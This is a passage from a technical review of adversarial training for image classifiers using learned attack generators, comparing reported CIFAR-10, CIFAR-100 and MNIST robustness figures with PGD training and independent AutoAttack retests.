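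The gain over PGD training is less certain than it appears from the table. Jiang and colleagues copied the 47.04% from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that classifier themselves. Results for PGD training vary a lot between papers, and Wang and Yu's widest CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way scored 60.15% under a ten-step attack. The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence for Jiang and colleagues' method, because they trained that baseline themselves. It scored 22.06% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 26.69% for the one-step gradient version of their method and 29.75% for the two-step version.

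PGD may also not have been the hardest test. When Jiang and colleagues used a smaller gradient-fed attack network that lowers the image's resolution, like a typical autoencoder, the CIFAR-10 classifier scored 53.02% under 20-step PGD but 42.72% under Carlini-Wagner. They found this network less stable to train, though adding a skip connection helped.

The saving in time is clearer. The one-step version took 47% as long per epoch as PGD training, and the two-step version took 61% as long. Both were still far slower than ordinary training, which took 107 seconds per epoch.

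Wang and Yu's generator also received only the image, yet their CIFAR-10 classifier scored 44.28% under ten-step PGD. Their training differed in several ways. The generator took five steps on each batch before each classifier update, so it could partly fit itself to those images, somewhat as PGD does. The gradient penalty may also have helped, but no experiment separates these effects.

Wang and Yu's classifier still depended heavily on the autoencoder it was trained with. When they trained a new 64-filter autoencoder against the finished classifier, accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%. The same kind of autoencoder reduced the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.30% to 71.26%. The default autoencoder in joint training also had 64 filters, so the classifier had apparently not been trained against the best attack that such a network could learn. Stopping training just after the defender's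 turn leaves this weakness.

### FUNN and longer attacks

FUNN's attacking autoencoder aims for the smallest change that makes the defender's reconstruction error at least β, which Vigouroux and Picard set to 0.01. They enforce this condition by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss. The formula in the paper is

γ · max(reconstruction error − β, 0)

with γ = 5. The sign is the wrong way round. If the reconstruction error is 0.004, the attack is too weak, but the printed penalty is zero. If the error is 0.02, the attack has succeeded, and the penalty is 0.05. An attacker that minimised this loss would do best by leaving the image alone. The correct term is γ · max(β − reconstruction error, 0), which gives 0.03 in the weak case and zero in the successful one.

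This is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiment. Vigouroux and Picard report that with a higher β, the attacker started turning digits into plain black images. That makes sense only if their program pushed the reconstruction error up towards β.

In the headline results, which used 50 steps, the L-infinity version of DeepFool succeeded on 100% of digits with features from an ordinary autoencoder and on 4.13% with features from FUNN. The L2 version succeeded on 94.41% and 0.54%, respectively. With 200 steps, however, the L-infinity attack on FUNN succeeded 89.20% of the time. The L2 attack's success rate on FUNN rose more slowly, to 1.35% at 200 steps and 15.25% at 1,000.

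The defence mostly slowed the search for adversarial examples. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which normally takes only a few steps when a classifier has useful gradients. An attack that needs 200 steps suggests that the gradients had become less useful for finding adversarial examples, although those examples still existed. To their credit, Vigouroux and Picard report the longer attacks and point out that papers on defences often omit such tests.

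The results for FGSM were similar. When it could change each pixel by at most 0.005, little more than one brightness step out of 255, it succeeded on 1.61% of digits with FUNN and 0.41% with the ordinary autoencoder. When larger changes were allowed, gradient attacks succeeded on nearly every digit. Vigouroux and Picard expected this because the attacking autoencoder had produced only very small changes in training.

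### What the better results were tested against

Wang and Yu's comparison with PGD training is the most favourable to image-only generators. Their limit was 8/256, and the attack had ten steps.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, PGD training | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
| Small, joint training | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
| Wide, PGD training | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% |
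| Wide, joint training | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% |

Joint training kept far more accuracy on clean images than PGD training did, which matters for a classifier that people rarely attack. Under PGD attack, joint training was also more accurate with the small network, but it was more than ten points less accurate with the wide one. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD training needs a large network, so the small classifier put PGD training at a disadvantage.

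The small network's lead is also fragile. In another experiment, Wang and Yu trained the same kind of classifier with several generators. With a 64-filter autoencoder, accuracy under PGD was 33.38%, well below the 44.28% in the table and the 41.16% for PGD training. The gap may come from step sizes and the number of updates, which they found mattered more than the generator's design.

The generator that received only the label did best in that experiment, at 37.70%. At any point in training, this generator can produce only ten patterns, one for each class. Training against ten patterns, even changing ones, seems unlikely to teach a classifier to resist every small perturbation. Some of these scores might drop under a longer attack.

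Wang and Yu present their method mainly as a defence against black-box attackers. They attacked each classifier with FGSM and PGD examples computed on three other networks, one for each kind of training. Under its strongest attack of the six, the small network had 66.74% accuracy with joint training and 55.72% with PGD training. The wide network did better with PGD training, at 68.82% against 62.71% with joint training. In both cases, the strongest attack on the jointly trained classifier came from another jointly trained network, so an attacker who guesses the training method gains a lot.

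Baytaş and Deb's generator turns 640 random numbers into a perturbation, without taking the image or the gradient as input. Without using labels, it learns to maximise the optimal transport distance between the classifier's features for clean and perturbed images. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one batch of features into the other. The classifier learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to keep the distance small. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255.

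| Attack | Joint training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |
| AdvGAN, newly trained | 72.44% | 84.98% |

Joint training looks much better under a short attack and much worse under the strongest one. Increasing the PGD attack from 7 to 100 steps lowered its score by 20 points, and the score was still falling, compared with a drop of 4 points for PGD training. In the AdvGAN result, a classifier that had trained against a generator was easier for a new generator to fool than one that had never trained against any.

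The method did better on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy under 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack was 38.25%, compared with 22.87% for PGD training. But there is reason to doubt scores of this kind. Baytaş and Deb borrow their distance measure from feature scattering, an earlier defence that has no generator. Feature scattering's designers reported 60.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports 36.64% under AutoAttack, which the paper introduced and used to retest about 50 models.

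The same retest is relevant to the highest scores that Jiang and colleagues report. They combined their gradient-fed attack network with adversarial interpolation, which also alters the training labels. The combination scored 79.20% on CIFAR-10 against 100 steps of PGD and 73.46% against Carlini-Wagner. The second figure almost equals the robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues reached four years later. But AutoAttack lowered the reported score for adversarial interpolation alone from 68.7% to 36.45%, so the combination probably has much of the same problem.

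ATGAN trains two defending networks together, rather than an attacker and a defender. *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) places an encoder-decoder in front of a classifier and updates both against PGD attacks on the whole system. AdvAE worked similarly but kept the classifier frozen. In ATGAN, the classifier is also the GAN discriminator, so it predicts both the image's label and whether the image is a clean original or an output of the encoder-decoder.

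ATGAN had mixed results against ordinary adversarial training. On street-view house numbers, it was more accurate at every training limit. On MNIST, it did better only when the attack's limit differed from the one used in training. On CIFAR-10, it beat an adversarially trained ResNet-18 when both were trained at 2/255, but did worse under every attack strength when both were trained at 8/255, the usual limit. Even the favourable results don't show that the GAN part helps, because the cleaner also makes the system larger.

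The best independent evidence on joint training with an attack network comes from a retest of the method in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019). Its generator receives the image, its gradient and random noise, and a term in the generator's loss rewards variety. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 score only from the reported 37.40% to 34.95%, so the original result was fairly reliable. But PGD training scored 44.04% in the same retest and was also more accurate on clean images (87.14% against 78.91%). The classifiers may have differed in size, which would account for some of the gap. On MNIST the two methods were nearly equal, at 87.99% and 88.50%.

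A classifier hardened by PGD training against one kind of perturbation, such as an L-infinity change, is often weak against others, and training on several kinds at once takes much more computation. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) later trained a noise generator to improve a classifier's robustness to several kinds of attack, in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*.
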